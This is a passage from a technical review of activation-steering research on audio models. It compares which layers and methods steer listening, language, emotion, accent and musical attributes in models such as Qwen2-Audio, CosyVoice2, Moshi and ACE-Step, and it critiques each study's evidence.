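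We can't yet attribute the gains to reasoning, because Ieong and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same length, which would also change some words. The average for Audio Flamingo 3 also combines opposite effects. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 42.9% on elementary maths but fell from 27.4% to 20.0% on college maths. They never steered the middle layers, so the results don't show that the last layers are the right place for this vector.

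### Making the model listen to the audio

Audio language models sometimes rely on the wording of a question and underuse the recording. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) looked for attention heads that indicate whether Qwen2-Audio is using the sound. They measured the share of attention that the last prompt token gives to the audio in each of the model's 1,024 heads, then correlated this share with whether the answer was right. The 20 heads with the strongest correlations are in nine layers between 14 and 26.

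They then ran each question twice, once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. The steering vector is the difference between the two activations, averaged over those nine layers, with more weight on layers that contain more of the 20 heads. But they added it only to the final activation, just before the model scores the possible answers.

This raised accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, sounds and music from 49.2% to 57.3%. The same procedure with 20 randomly chosen heads gained only 2.2 points, and the best vector from a single layer reached 53.8%. So the layers that supply the vector affect accuracy even when it is applied in the same place.

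Such a late edit can work because the difference the audio makes at layer 20 is still in the residual stream at the end. Adding β times that difference raises its weight from 1 to roughly 1 + β. The vector needs no further processing because it directly raises the scores of answers that the audio already made more likely. This suits questions with one-token answers, but the study didn't test longer replies.

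Lin and Lee (2026), in *Steering Where to Listen*, used a steering vector to increase the share of Qwen2-Audio's attention on audio tokens, mainly in the later layers. They made the vector by keeping the recording fixed and contrasting an instruction such as "Focus on the meaningful part of the audio" with one to focus on all of it. The share hardly changed when they used a vector that contrasted audio with silence, or when they put the focus instruction in the prompt.

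To test whether the extra attention went to the right place, the researchers joined three sounds into one recording, such as a cat, a frog and a French speaker, and steered the model towards one of them. Given the target sound's length, they took the stretch of that length where attention rose by the largest proportion as the predicted position. This stretch covered 60.9% of the target sound in Qwen2-Audio and 68.7% in Audio Flamingo 3, compared with 27.7% for random placement. When they asked the models for the start time instead, coverage was 31.8% and 46.8%, respectively.

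Lin and Lee's layer ablation varied only the layers from which they read attention. Reading from all layers instead of the later half lowered the overlap by about 5%. They added steering vectors at every layer, so a late layer receives the accumulated effect of the vectors added below it. Stronger changes in late attention therefore don't show that late layers are the best place to intervene. Lin and Lee also describe the middle sound as the hardest to locate in both models, but their results for Qwen2-Audio are 73.4% for the middle sound and 36.9% for the first.

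### Steering at the right moment

Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time, so the same layer has to switch between the two tasks. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang et al., 2026) applies the logit lens to one such model, PersonaPlex. Its intermediate layers predict the user's next words while the user speaks and the model's own output while the model speaks. The final layers favour the model's own output throughout, because they must produce something at every step, even if it is silence.

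When a user interrupts, the intermediate layers take seven or eight steps, or about 0.6 seconds, to return to predicting the user. That is roughly the time it takes to say "submarine", so Chang and colleagues wrote interruptions that are hard to answer without the first word, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?"

They subtracted activations in the speaking state from those in the listening state and added the difference when the interruption began. Correct answers rose from 28% to 45%, and the share of replies that mentioned the first word or a synonym rose from 40% to 72%. Timing matters because a vector added a second later would miss the first word. The logit-lens results suggest looking for the vector below the final layers, where the two states differ most.

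Timing also matters when researchers choose which parts of a network to edit. In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) searched SeamlessM4T, Meta's speech and text translation model, for neurons (single numbers in the activations) that distinguish the language the model is writing. They searched separately at different decoding steps, averaging each neuron over the tokens up to that step. Then they set the 1,000 neurons most associated with a language and the 1,000 least associated with it to median values, and measured how much of a transcript switched to that language's script.

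| Language spoken | Language steered towards | Neurons from step 1 | Neurons from step 6 | Neurons from step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Chinese | 0.0% | 75.0% | 85.8% |
| French | Japanese | 0.0% | 65.3% | 86.8% |
| Japanese | French | 0.1% | 33.6% | 43.8% |
| Chinese | German | 0.6% | 91.7% | 95.6% |

Neurons identified at the first step gave almost no control, and random neurons gave none at any step. At the first step the decoder hasn't written any words, so a neuron that distinguishes languages there may be responding to the input or to a language tag. Neurons involved in writing Chinese can probably be identified only once there is Chinese text to continue. The table lists the steps at which the researchers identified the neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that an edit must wait until step 6.

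Nakai and colleagues also found that the neurons worked on written input as well as speech. When the model had to repeat a text, neurons from step 11 switched an average of 40% of the output, compared with 81% for speech. But switching the script doesn't guarantee a usable transcript. In a hand check of German and Chinese, five of ten steered transcripts became repetitive with neurons from step 6 or step 11, compared with one of ten with neurons from step 1.

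### Turning audio down when the task doesn't need it

A model should sometimes ignore its audio input. *Selective Listening* (Sun, Xu and Dou, 2026) gave models written exam questions together with unrelated sounds or speech. Adding environmental sounds changed 16.1% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers on one large set of questions. Its accuracy barely moved, from 67.4% to 67.6%, because the sounds corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

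Their edit acts in the speech encoder, not the backbone. It multiplies the output of layer 26 of 32 by 0.25 unless the instruction asks for audio. This reduced the share of answers that changed from 16.1% to 12.6%. In Phi-4-Multimodal the edit is at the last encoder layer, and in Voxtral Mini it is at the second-last. The researchers compared only late layers, so the agreement between models doesn't rule out earlier ones. Replacing a single activation didn't consistently reproduce the effect of the sound, which suggests the effect is spread over several places.

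Multiplying the encoder's stream by 0.25 doesn't necessarily make the audio four times weaker, because the later layers of encoders like Whisper's read a normalised copy of the stream and still add about as much as before. Suppose the stream has length 100 at layer 26 and the last six layers add 50 in the same direction. Multiplying by 0.25 at layer 26 reduces the final length from 150 to 75, and the earlier layers' share of it falls from 67% (100 of 150) to 33% (25 of 75).

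Whether to apply the edit matters more than its exact depth. Leaving it on during transcription raised Qwen2.5-Omni's WER from 17.7% to 98.6%. Switching it off when the instruction asks for a transcript restores the original 17.7%, because the model is then unedited. If a system can detect from the instruction that a question doesn't need audio, leaving out the recording is simpler than applying the edit. For Qwen2.5-Omni, which the researchers ran without random sampling, that would remove all of the changed answers.

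## Which layers steer the emotion of generated speech?

In generators that combine a language model with a flow-matching network, the evidence favours steering emotion in the language model. The best layers are in the first half of the stack in one such model and just past the middle in another. Steering the flow-matching network also changes the emotion but alters the speaker's voice more. Steering at a suitable layer can still produce the wrong emotion. In Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model, the steering vectors for anger and surprise both made speech sound happy, largely because they point in similar directions.

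### Which part sets the emotion?

In CosyVoice2, both the language model and the flow-matching network receive information from a reference recording. *CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave one an emotional reference and the other a neutral one. It produced each sentence in several emotions and compared the pitch and energy contours using a concordance correlation, which is 1 when two contours coincide.

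When only the language model received the emotional reference, the average correlation between versions was 0.11 for pitch and 0.31 for energy. When only the flow-matching network received it, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.74. The reference therefore changed pitch and energy much more through the language model than through the flow-matching network.

Some of this difference may be unrelated to emotion. Changing the reference makes the language model choose different tokens, so even two neutral references would give somewhat different contours. The comparison would be more convincing with a pair of neutral references as a baseline.

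### Steering the flow-matching network

*EmoSteer-TTS* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) steered emotion in the flow-matching stage of three generators. It compared layers in F5-TTS, which has no separate language model, so its 22 layers have to determine the delivery as well as produce the sound. The results may not apply to the flow-matching network of a hybrid system, which receives a plan for the delivery as tokens.

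To build a vector, they generate speech from neutral and emotional references, stretch the activations to a common length and subtract the neutral mean from the emotional mean at each position. They then test each position's difference by adding it throughout a neutral utterance and scoring the result with the emotion classifier emotion2vec. A weighted average of the differences from the 200 highest-scoring positions gives one vector per layer. During generation, they add this vector at every position and rescale the activations to their original magnitude. Because many of the test scores also come from emotion2vec, the search may favour vectors that improve the classifier's scores more than the emotion a listener hears.

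Steering layers 8–14 worked slightly better than steering layers 1–7, and steering layers 15–22 worked least well. Steering five spaced layers (1, 6, 11, 16 and 21) had a much stronger effect than steering any of these bands. The spaced set has fewer layers than any band, so its advantage doesn't come from steering more layers. Steering again at later layers may restore an earlier change as it fades, but the study doesn't test this.

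F5-TTS produces a spectrogram in 32 steps. Steering only the first third of the steps had little effect, probably because the activations still mostly reflect noise. Steering the middle or last third worked better, and steering all the steps worked best.

At a steering strength of 2, the similarity of F5-TTS's speech to real emotional recordings rose from 0.055 to 0.275. Word error rate rose from 2.1% to 2.8%, and speaker similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.64. At a strength of 3, the speech could become unintelligible.

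### Choosing layers in the language model

*CoCoEmo* selects both a layer and a point within it. Wang, Tan and colleagues ran probes at ten points in each layer, including the attention queries and the feed-forward output. Emotions were easiest to separate in the attention output, especially in layers 10–17 of CosyVoice2's 24-layer language model. In IndexTTS2, another hybrid generator with a 24-layer language model, the best range was layers 5–10.

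Here "attention output" means the vector a before a matrix W_O maps it into the residual stream. Adding a steering vector v at this point gives

h + W_O(a + αv) = h + W_O a + αW_O v

so the edit also adds a fixed vector, αW_O v, to the stream. The choice of operation mainly determines which direction the experimenter finds. *CoCoEmo* then rescales the edited attention output to its original length, which means that the edit can change it by at most twice that length, however large α is. This may be why the method tolerates strengths of 4 or 5.

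Steering CosyVoice2 one layer at a time had the strongest effects at layers 17 and 14. Across layers, probe accuracy correlated with the steering effect at 0.51, so it was a rough guide to where to steer emotion. In the speaking-rate study by Verdini and colleagues, it was almost no guide at all.

Probe accuracy was less useful in IndexTTS2, where emotion was easy to read in the shallow layers but *CoCoEmo* describes steering there as relatively ineffective. The proposed reason is that the model receives an explicit emotion signal as input, which continues to influence later layers and overrides the edit. The researchers' selection of layers only partly supports this. They added layers in order of their individual effects and looked for the highest strength that raised WER by no more than 0.5 points:

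| Model | Layers steered | Highest usable strength | Probability of target emotion | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | None | – | 0.023 | 4.31% |
| CosyVoice2 | 17 | 5.5 | 0.219 | 4.72% |
| CosyVoice2 | 17, 14 | 4.5 | 0.251 | 4.70% |
| CosyVoice2 | 17, 14, 18, 10 | 3.0 | 0.180 | 4.69% |
| IndexTTS2 | None | – | 0.041 | 4.87% |
| IndexTTS2 | 6 | 7.0 | 0.129 | 5.00% |
| IndexTTS2 | 6, 8 | 6.5 | 0.251 | 5.00% |
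| IndexTTS2 | 6, 8, 1 | 6.0 | 0.483 | 5.12% |
| IndexTTS2 | 6, 8, 1, 7, 2 | 4.0 | 0.527 | 5.15% |

In IndexTTS2, steering a shallow layer (layer 1) along with deeper ones nearly doubled the effect, but steering layer 0 made the speech much harder to understand. In CosyVoice2, steering more than two layers brought no benefit because the usable steering strength fell.

On the acted speech collections used to make the vectors, steering scored higher than the models' built-in controls. At a strength of 6, the target emotion's probability was 0.366 in CosyVoice2, compared with 0.278 for a written instruction. In IndexTTS2 it was 0.433, compared with 0.226 for the built-in emotion weights. The advantage disappeared on IEMOCAP, a collection of conversations that the researchers hadn't used to make the vectors. There, steering scored 0.590 in CosyVoice2, compared with 0.575 for the built-in control,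 and 0.614 in IndexTTS2, compared with 0.639. Listeners rated only naturalness, so the evidence about emotion comes from a classifier.

A trained edit can work even at the language model's output. *EmoShift* learns a matrix for each emotion and applies it to the output embeddings of the language model in CosyVoice, an earlier version of CosyVoice2, so the edit depends on the activation and isn't a constant vector. Emotion accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.3% at the strength used in training, and to 75.9% at three times that strength, where WER was 11.6% instead of 7.4%. At four times the training strength, accuracy fell below that of the original model.

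### Emotion and speaker are harder to separate in the flow-matching network

Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, compared CosyVoice2's language model with its flow-matching network. They trained emotion probes on some speakers and tested them on new recordings of the same speakers and on different speakers. In the language model, accuracy at the best layer was 80% for familiar speakers and 71% for new ones. In the flow-matching network, it was 89% and 62%. A probe that works much better for familiar speakers has probably learned how those people sound when angry or sad, and a steering vector from the same activations is likely to carry some of their vocal characteristics too.

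The study also estimated intrinsic dimension, the measure that Cheng and colleagues used on Whisper, around individual points. Combining all the emotions raised the estimate by an average of 0.84 in the language model and lowered it by 1.48 in the flow-matching network. Wang, Bailey and Dang conclude that emotions have more distinct directions in the language model, which should make them easier to mix. They also call the language model's emotion space low-dimensional, but its estimated dimension is about 28, compared with about 13 for the flow-matching network.

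They then steered towards mixed emotions. If two of three people had labelled a recording happy and the third had labelled it sad, the steering vector was two thirds happiness and one third sadness. The table combines their results with results for additional steering strengths reported in *CoCoEmo*. "Order" is the rank correlation between the intended proportions and the changes in emotion probability. CREMA-D is one of the datasets used to make the vectors.

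| Part steered | Strength | CREMA-D: emotion | CREMA-D: order | CREMA-D: speaker similarity | IEMOCAP: emotion | IEMOCAP: order | IEMOCAP: speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.065 | – | 0.871 | 0.197 | – | 0.888 |
| Flow matching | 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.836 | 0.257 | 0.216 | 0.869 |
| Flow matching | 2.0 | 0.160 | 0.193 | 0.807 | 0.272 | 0.117 | 0.844 |
| Language model | 5.0 | 0.149 | 0.209 | 0.870 | 0.253 | 0.215 | 0.890 |
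| Both | 1.5 | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.832 | 0.266 | 0.246 | 0.869 |
| Both | 2.0 | 0.163 | 0.176 | 0.808 | 0.274 | 0.170 | 0.845 |

For a similar amount of emotion, steering the language model leaves the voice almost unchanged, while steering the flow-matching network makes it less like the reference speaker's. This fits the design of CosyVoice2, in which only the flow-matching network receives a speaker embedding.

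The evidence for better control over proportions is weaker. On IEMOCAP, flow-matching steering at strength 1.5 does as well as steering the language model, but the geometric comparison omits that strength. The order scores also change erratically between strengths 1.5 and 2.0, so small differences probably mean little.

Steering both parts may also work better than these results suggest, because the researchers didn't combine each part's best setting. They used the same number for both strengths, although 2 is strong for the flow-matching network and weak for the language model.

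### Moshi: the right layers, the wrong emotion

Kuli steered the 32-layer backbone of Moshi, which listens and speaks at the same time, towards anger, happiness, sadness and surprise. Kuli made Moshi process real recordings as if it were producing them, using 800 clips per emotion from ten speakers, and built the steering vectors from the last few frames of each clip.

A probe classified emotion above chance throughout the stack. On speakers not in its training data, its accuracy over four emotions and neutral speech was 47% at layer 0, 60% at layer 8 and 55% at layer 24 (chance is 20%). But at layer 0, it distinguished anger from happiness only 57% of the time (chance is 50%).

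Kuli added the vectors at these three layers, with pushes of 30%, 22% and 7% of the stream's typical length. In preliminary work, spreading the push this way worked better than concentrating it at specific layers, but the paper gives no figures for that comparison, so the evidence for spreading is weak.

In the main test, Moshi spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences with fixed wording. Without steering, its word error rate was 24.3%, partly because Kuli used a compressed version of the model.

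| Vector added | Probability of intended emotion | Strongest rival, excluding neutral | Score of real speech | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.177 | Happiness, 0.328 | 0.717 | 32.2% |
| Happiness | 0.481 | Surprise, 0.276 | 0.633 | 61.8% |
| Sadness | 0.650 | Happiness, 0.037 | 0.448 | 51.4% |
| Surprise | 0.136 | Happiness, 0.463 | 0.458 | 71.5% |

Only steering towards sadness reached its target, while steering towards anger or surprise shifted the speech towards happiness. Steered sad speech scored higher than real sad speech, but the comparison favours the method because Kuli excluded generated clips with less than 1.5 seconds of voice and didn't apply that filter to the real ones. Another set of real sad recordings that passed the filter averaged 0.720.

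Moshi's speech also drifted towards happiness when the model generated its own words in conversation. Anger scored 0.189 and surprise 0.143, both below happiness. Sadness fell to 0.313, so how well it could be steered depended on the setting. These results are noisier because 58–71% of the replies were too short to score.

Four random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers, had little effect. The neutral probability was 0.60 without steering, 0.53 to 0.60 with random vectors, and 0.01 to 0.13 with the emotion vectors. WER also stayed between 21% and 29% with random vectors. The change in emotion and the loss of intelligibility therefore depend on the direction of the added vector, not just its length.

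### Why a readable emotion can have a poor steering vector

Kuli compared the emotion directions by cosine similarity, building one set of vectors from five speakers and another from the other five so that the sets shared no voices. At layer 24, surprise was almost as close to anger and happiness as each was to itself across the two sets. The two anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65, compared with 0.60 between anger and surprise. The two happiness vectors had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between happiness and surprise. Sadness was more distinct, and the cosine between its two vectors was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

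A two-dimensional example shows how a probe can succeed where these vectors fail. Suppose neutral speech is at (0, 0), anger at (4, 1) and surprise at (4, −1). A probe can separate anger from surprise perfectly by the sign of the second number. But their steering vectors are also (4, 1) and (4, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 15/17, or about 0.88. Adding either one mainly raises the first number, which might represent how excited the speaker sounds. The probe uses the difference between anger and surprise, while each steering vector is an emotion's difference from neutral speech, which is mostly the same for both emotions.

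Kuli tried to remove the shared part. With s as the main direction common to the four emotion vectors, scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

v_β = v − (1 − β)(v · s)s

where β is the fraction of the shared part that remains. If s is (1, 0) in the example, β = 0.5 gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is only 0.6. With β = 0, the vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1). They are now opposites, but neither makes the speaker sound excited. Kuli scaled each edited vector back to the same length before adding it, so the size of the push stayed the same.

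| Vector added | Shared part kept | Probability of intended emotion | Strongest rival | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | All | 0.184 | Happiness, 0.334 | 32.2% |
| Anger | Half | 0.288 | Happiness, 0.162 | 22.6% |
| Anger | None | 0.016 | Happiness, 0.040 | 23.0% |
| Surprise | All | 0.139 | Happiness, 0.414 | 77.6% |
| Surprise | Half | 0.044 | Happiness, 0.427 | 82.5% |
| Surprise | None | 0.031 | Sadness, 0.389 | 79.1% |

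Keeping half of the shared part made anger stronger than happiness and eliminated the increase in WER. Removing all of it made the anger vector useless, so the shared part also carries something needed to produce anger. Surprise only got worse. Sadness barely changed, as expected, because its vector has little in common with the shared direction.

The anger result shows that depth alone can't explain the failure, because only the direction of the push changed, while its size and the layers stayed the same. Information about emotion was also available where Kuli intervened, since a probe separated anger, happiness and surprise with 66% accuracy at layer 8 and 68% at layer 24, where chance is 33%. Moving the push between the three layers probably wouldn't help much, since the shared direction accounts for 61–64% of the squared length of the scaled vectors at each of them. The main experiments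 used only one set of layers, so others might still work better.

Part of the shortfall for anger comes from how Moshi renders speech. When Kuli passed real angry recordings through the model's own output, their anger score fell from 0.791 to 0.315. Rendering doesn't explain the result for surprise, because surprised recordings kept 77% of their score. Kuli tested one model with one classifier and no listeners, so the cosine check may not predict steering as well elsewhere.

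### Steering individual neurons

In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) edited a small set of neurons instead of adding a vector to the whole stream. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Kimi-Audio to repeat a neutral recording with a given emotion. Using only the attempts that expressed the emotion and kept the words, they recorded how often each feed-forward neuron was active. For each emotion, they ranked the neurons most active for it by how far their activation rate exceeded their rate for the next-highest emotion, and kept 0.5% of all neurons.

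In Qwen2.5-Omni, these neurons cluster in layers 11–15 of 28. In Kimi-Audio they are mainly in layers 19–22 of 28, and in MiniCPM-o they are spread over the second half of the layers. The researchers edited all the selected neurons together, so their locations don't show which layers have the most effect.

The edit multiplies each selected neuron's gate by 1 + α. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often emotion2vec and a second judge, Qwen3-Omni, recognised the intended emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni's speech. Without the edit, they recognised it 25.1% and 11.9% of the time, respectively.

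| Strength α | emotion2vec | Qwen3-Omni | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 19.0% |
| 0.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 | 19.3% |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.1 | 20.7% |
| 1.0 | +4.3 | +3.6 | 29.7% |
| 2.0 | +8.9 | +20.7 | 203.7% |

The effect depends on the choice of neurons. At α = 1, steering random neurons raised the emotion2vec rate by only 0.5 points, and steering neurons for a different emotion raised it by 0.3. Silencing the selected neurons made the intended emotion less common. In a listening test at α = 1, 20 people preferred the edited version in 62% of comparisons and the original in 27%.

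But at α = 2 the model made about two errors for every word it should have spoken. Zhao and colleagues calculate the word error rate from the text that the model writes alongside its speech, so these errors aren't just unclear pronunciation. The automatic naturalness score fell only from 4.00 to 3.91, because the model still spoke fluently even though it said the wrong words.

The same procedure had almost no effect on emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni's speech synthesis module. WER hardly changed either, but it is a poor measure of damage there because the text comes from the language model. The results from the other models are less encouraging. At α = 1, the edit barely affected MiniCPM-o, and in Kimi-Audio the two judges disagreed on the size of the gain (1.2 versus 7.7 points).

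### Steering sparse features

Sparse autoencoders are another way to find a direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one on layer 16 of IndexTTS2's language model. They used 56,000 utterances, made up of 400 texts each spoken in seven emotions and 20 voices. The autoencoder represents each activation using 32 of its 4,096 features.

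To find features for an emotion, they compare matched emotional and neutral versions of the same sentence. If a feature is active in 90 of 100 angry sentences and 30 of the neutral ones, its score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. They then add α to the features with the highest scores. If d_j is the direction of feature j, the result is approximately

h' = h + α Σ d_j

summed over the selected features. This is still a single fixed vector added at every token. What differs from ordinary steering is how the researchers choose the direction, and leaving out features that several emotions share might avoid the problem in Moshi. Their selection doesn't guarantee this, though, because it compares each emotion only with neutral speech.

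Du and colleagues report that steering these features works as well as or better than steering with a mean difference, and that some features affect particular qualities such as pitch. A negative α reduces an emotion. They trained the autoencoder only at layer 16, so they can't tell whether another layer would work better. Layer 16 is well above layers 6, 8 and 1, which *CoCoEmo* selected in the same model, so useful emotion directions probably aren't limited to those layers.

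*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) found features for laughter, speech sounds, accent prompts and speaker gender in CosyVoice3's language model. Steering raised the probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79. Other edits changed the speaker's apparent gender or the speaking rate while preserving the words. Laughter is a more distinct event than anger or surprise, so this result doesn't show that features can separate similar emotions equally well.

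### Removing an accent while keeping the voice

Work on accent compares layers more clearly than most work on emotion. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (Yang and Hansen, 2026) steered Qwen3-TTS to copy a speaker's voice without their Mandarin accent. They calculated the difference in activations between accented and American speech at seven of the 28 layers, then subtracted it at one layer at a time, only on the generated tokens.

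Each speaker in the data has only one accent, so the vectors could also have encoded the speakers' voices. To reduce this risk, the researchers randomly altered the pitch and timbre of about 70% of the reference recordings while leaving the pronunciation largely intact.

At a strength of 1, layers 15 and 20 gave the best balance between changing the accent and keeping the voice. Early and late layers preserved the voice better but changed the accent less. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with layers counted from 0.

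| Layer steered | Classified as Mandarin-accented | Classified as American | Speaker similarity | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 1.1% | 0.84 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 79.9% | 0.76 | 2.6% |
| 15 | 9.5% | 88.7% | 0.76 | 2.2% |

Layer 15 is close to layer 14, where steering had the most effect on speaking rate in the same family of models. At a strength of 2, steering early layers often stopped the model from finishing an utterance, so their weaker effect at a strength of 1 doesn't mean they simply needed a larger push. However, the strength multiplies the raw difference at each layer, so the same strength may have been a larger push relative to the stream at some layers than at others.

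Some of the fall in speaker similarity comes from the change of accent itself. Yang and Hansen estimated which directions in the speaker embeddings reflect accent, and removing them shrank the fall by about a quarter. More than 95% of the steered utterances still passed as the original speaker in an automatic check, and listeners rated the similarity of timbre above 4.1 out of 5.

The vectors also helped with new speakers whose English was less fluent. Steering layer 15 raised the share of speech classified as American from 0% to 48.9% and cut WER from 56.4% to 32.4%, but the model successfully completed only 92% of utterances, down from 97%. The accent classifier labelled only 3.1% of the unsteered speech as Mandarin-accented, so it is a poor measure of how much accent remained in these voices.

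## Do music and sound generators have a few layers that control each attribute?

Three text-to-music diffusion models each have a few layers with unusually strong control over tempo, mood, voices, instruments and genre. These attributes mostly share the same layers. Steering only those layers usually works better than steering every layer, although tempo also responds to steering elsewhere. The evidence from MusicGen, an autoregressive generator, is less clear because it comes from adding steering vectors at every layer.

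### Giving one layer a different prompt

Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models Through Activation Steering*, used activation patching on AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and ACE-Step. In these models, a written prompt influences the audio through cross-attention. Each audio frame produces a query, and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value. The frame receives an average of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. If c is the encoded prompt and W_K and W_V are a layer's learned matrices, the keys and values are

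K = cW_K

V = cW_V

Because they depend only on the prompt, replacing them at one layer amounts to giving that layer a different prompt.

To test tempo, the researchers took captions such as one for a country piece with a "slow tempo", and had GPT-4 write a copy that says "fast" instead. They generated music from the slow prompt and stored every layer's keys and values. Then they generated music from the fast prompt, but used the stored slow keys and values at one layer. If the music comes out slow, that layer can set the tempo even though all the other layers received the fast prompt. They repeated this for each layer and calculated

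impact = (s_patched − s_fast) / (s_slow − s_fast)

where s is the music's similarity to the description "slow". For tempo, the similarity comes from MuQ, a network that compares music with text. Suppose s is 0.10 for the fast prompt, 0.30 for the slow prompt and 0.20 for the patched run. The impact is then 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.5, so patching one layer produced half of the full change.

The main search used up to 256 prompt pairs per attribute, with eight random seeds per pair. In ACE-Step, 34 pairs per attribute were enough to find the same two layers. A search of that size over ten attributes generates 10 × (24 + 2) × 34 × 8 = 70,720 clips, which takes about 33 hours on one GPU.

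### Depth when every layer runs again

In the steering tests, ACE-Step ran its 24 layers at each of 30 denoising steps, so an edit to two layers acted 60 times on the whole track. Each step's output changes the noisy track, which then enters the first layer again, so an edit at layer 24 in the first step can affect all 24 layers in the second. In a language model, late edits may be limited because few layers follow them. This should matter less in ACE-Step, except near the last step.

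A diffusion model revises the entire track at every step, unlike an autoregressive generator, which leaves finished tokens unchanged. Only the revised track passes to the next step, so an edit lasts only if it changes the output of the layer stack.

Staniszewski and colleagues calculated a separate steering vector for each denoising step. Patching a layer throughout generation can show that the layer matters, but not at which denoising steps. Timing could be important, since steering only the first third of the steps had little effect on emotion in F5-TTS.

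### The same layers for different attributes

The table gives each layer's impact averaged over the attributes. The researchers selected layers with an average impact of at least 0.10.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Selected layers and their impact | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 64 | 45 (0.33), 46 (0.15), 51 (0.36) | 0.70–0.80 |
| Stable Audio Open | 24 | 12 (0.22), 13 (0.51), 14 (0.12) | 0.50–0.58 |
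| ACE-Step | 24 | 7 (0.29), 8 (0.49) | 0.29–0.33 |

These groups depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.05 adds layers 5, 6 and 19 in Stable Audio Open and layer 6 in ACE-Step. ACE-Step's pair is the same at any threshold from 0.10 to 0.20.

The selected layers are not at the same relative depth across the three models. AudioLDM2 is also hard to compare with the other two because it is a U-Net, a network that compresses its input and then expands it again. Its influential layers are in the expanding half.

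The study patched only cross-attention, not self-attention, feed-forward blocks or the residual stream. It therefore shows where the prompt's description of tempo has the most influence, but other parts of the model still have to turn that description into a rhythm. The study tested only musical attributes, so the results may not apply to sounds such as rain or footsteps.

### Steering those layers, all layers or the others

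For steering, Staniszewski and colleagues took the difference between the average cross-attention outputs for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as "fast song" and "slow song" versions of the same descriptions. They scaled the difference to length 1 at each layer and added it at all layers, only the influential ones, or all except the influential ones. In AudioLDM2, the influential group for this test was all the layers from 45 to 51.

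Stronger steering usually has more effect but also changes more of the original music. The researchers varied the strength and plotted the gain in similarity to the target against LPAPS, a measure of perceptual distance from the unsteered track. The score is the area under this curve, up to the amount of change that replacing the prompt would cause. A higher score means more of the intended effect for the same change to the audio. The table gives the scores for adding each attribute, measured with MuQ. Scores are best compared within a row because MuQ may not respond equally to every attribute.

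| Model | Attribute | All layers | Influential layers only | All other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | Piano | 0.331 | 0.930 | 0.099 |
| AudioLDM2 | Faster tempo | 0.236 | 0.300 | 0.201 |
| AudioLDM2 | Happier mood | −0.066 | 0.089 | −0.130 |
| AudioLDM2 | Female voice | 0.095 | 0.304 | −0.045 |
| Stable Audio Open | Piano | 0.792 | 0.742 | 0.383 |
| Stable Audio Open | Faster tempo | 0.268 | 0.323 | 0.183 |
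| Stable Audio Open | Happier mood | 0.074 | 0.119 | 0.034 |
| Stable Audio Open | Female voice | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.030 |
| ACE-Step | Piano | 0.060 | 0.141 | −0.008 |
| ACE-Step | Faster tempo | 0.095 | 0.111 | 0.059 |
| ACE-Step | Happier mood | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| ACE-Step | Female voice | 0.020 | 0.029 | −0.002 |

Steering only the influential layers gives the best score in 11 of the 12 rows. The researchers call these layers a "semantic bottleneck" and conclude that the other layers can't introduce an attribute on their own. That conclusion fits the results for piano and female voice in ACE-Step, but it is too strong for tempo, because steering only the other layers achieves 53–67% of the influential layers' tempo score, depending on the model.

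Scaling every vector to length 1 may also put all-layer steering at a disadvantage, because a layer where the two prompts produce almost the same output gets a vector as long as layer 8's. Raw mean differences would be shorter at such layers, so using them might narrow the gap.

The advantage in ACE-Step also holds when changes to the audio are measured by harmony, rhythm, melody or musical structure instead of LPAPS. With each of these measures, restricting the mean-difference vector to layers 7 and 8 raised the average MuQ score by 36–53%.

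Production quality, an automatic score from 1 to 10, started at 7.40. At full strength, steering all layers lowered it by 0.05 and steering only layers 7 and 8 raised it by 0.10, so neither version reduced quality much. In a listening study with 32 sessions, people rated how well each edit introduced the attribute while preserving the music. They preferred the two-layer version in 47% of comparisons and the all-layer version in 15%.

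### Confining other methods to the same two layers

Restricting an edit to layers 7 and 8 of ACE-Step doesn't help every method. The scores below, again from MuQ, are averages over edits that add or remove each of nine attributes.

| Method | What it changes | All layers | Layers 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | Activations | 0.075 | 0.104 |
| AUSteer | Selected activation dimensions | 0.081 | 0.096 |
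| Sparse autoencoder features | Activations | Not tested | 0.118 |
| FreeSliders | The model's prediction at each step | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| Prompt switching | The prompt during the later steps | 0.084 | 0.068 |
| Concept Sliders | Weights, through LoRA | 0.086 | 0.068 |

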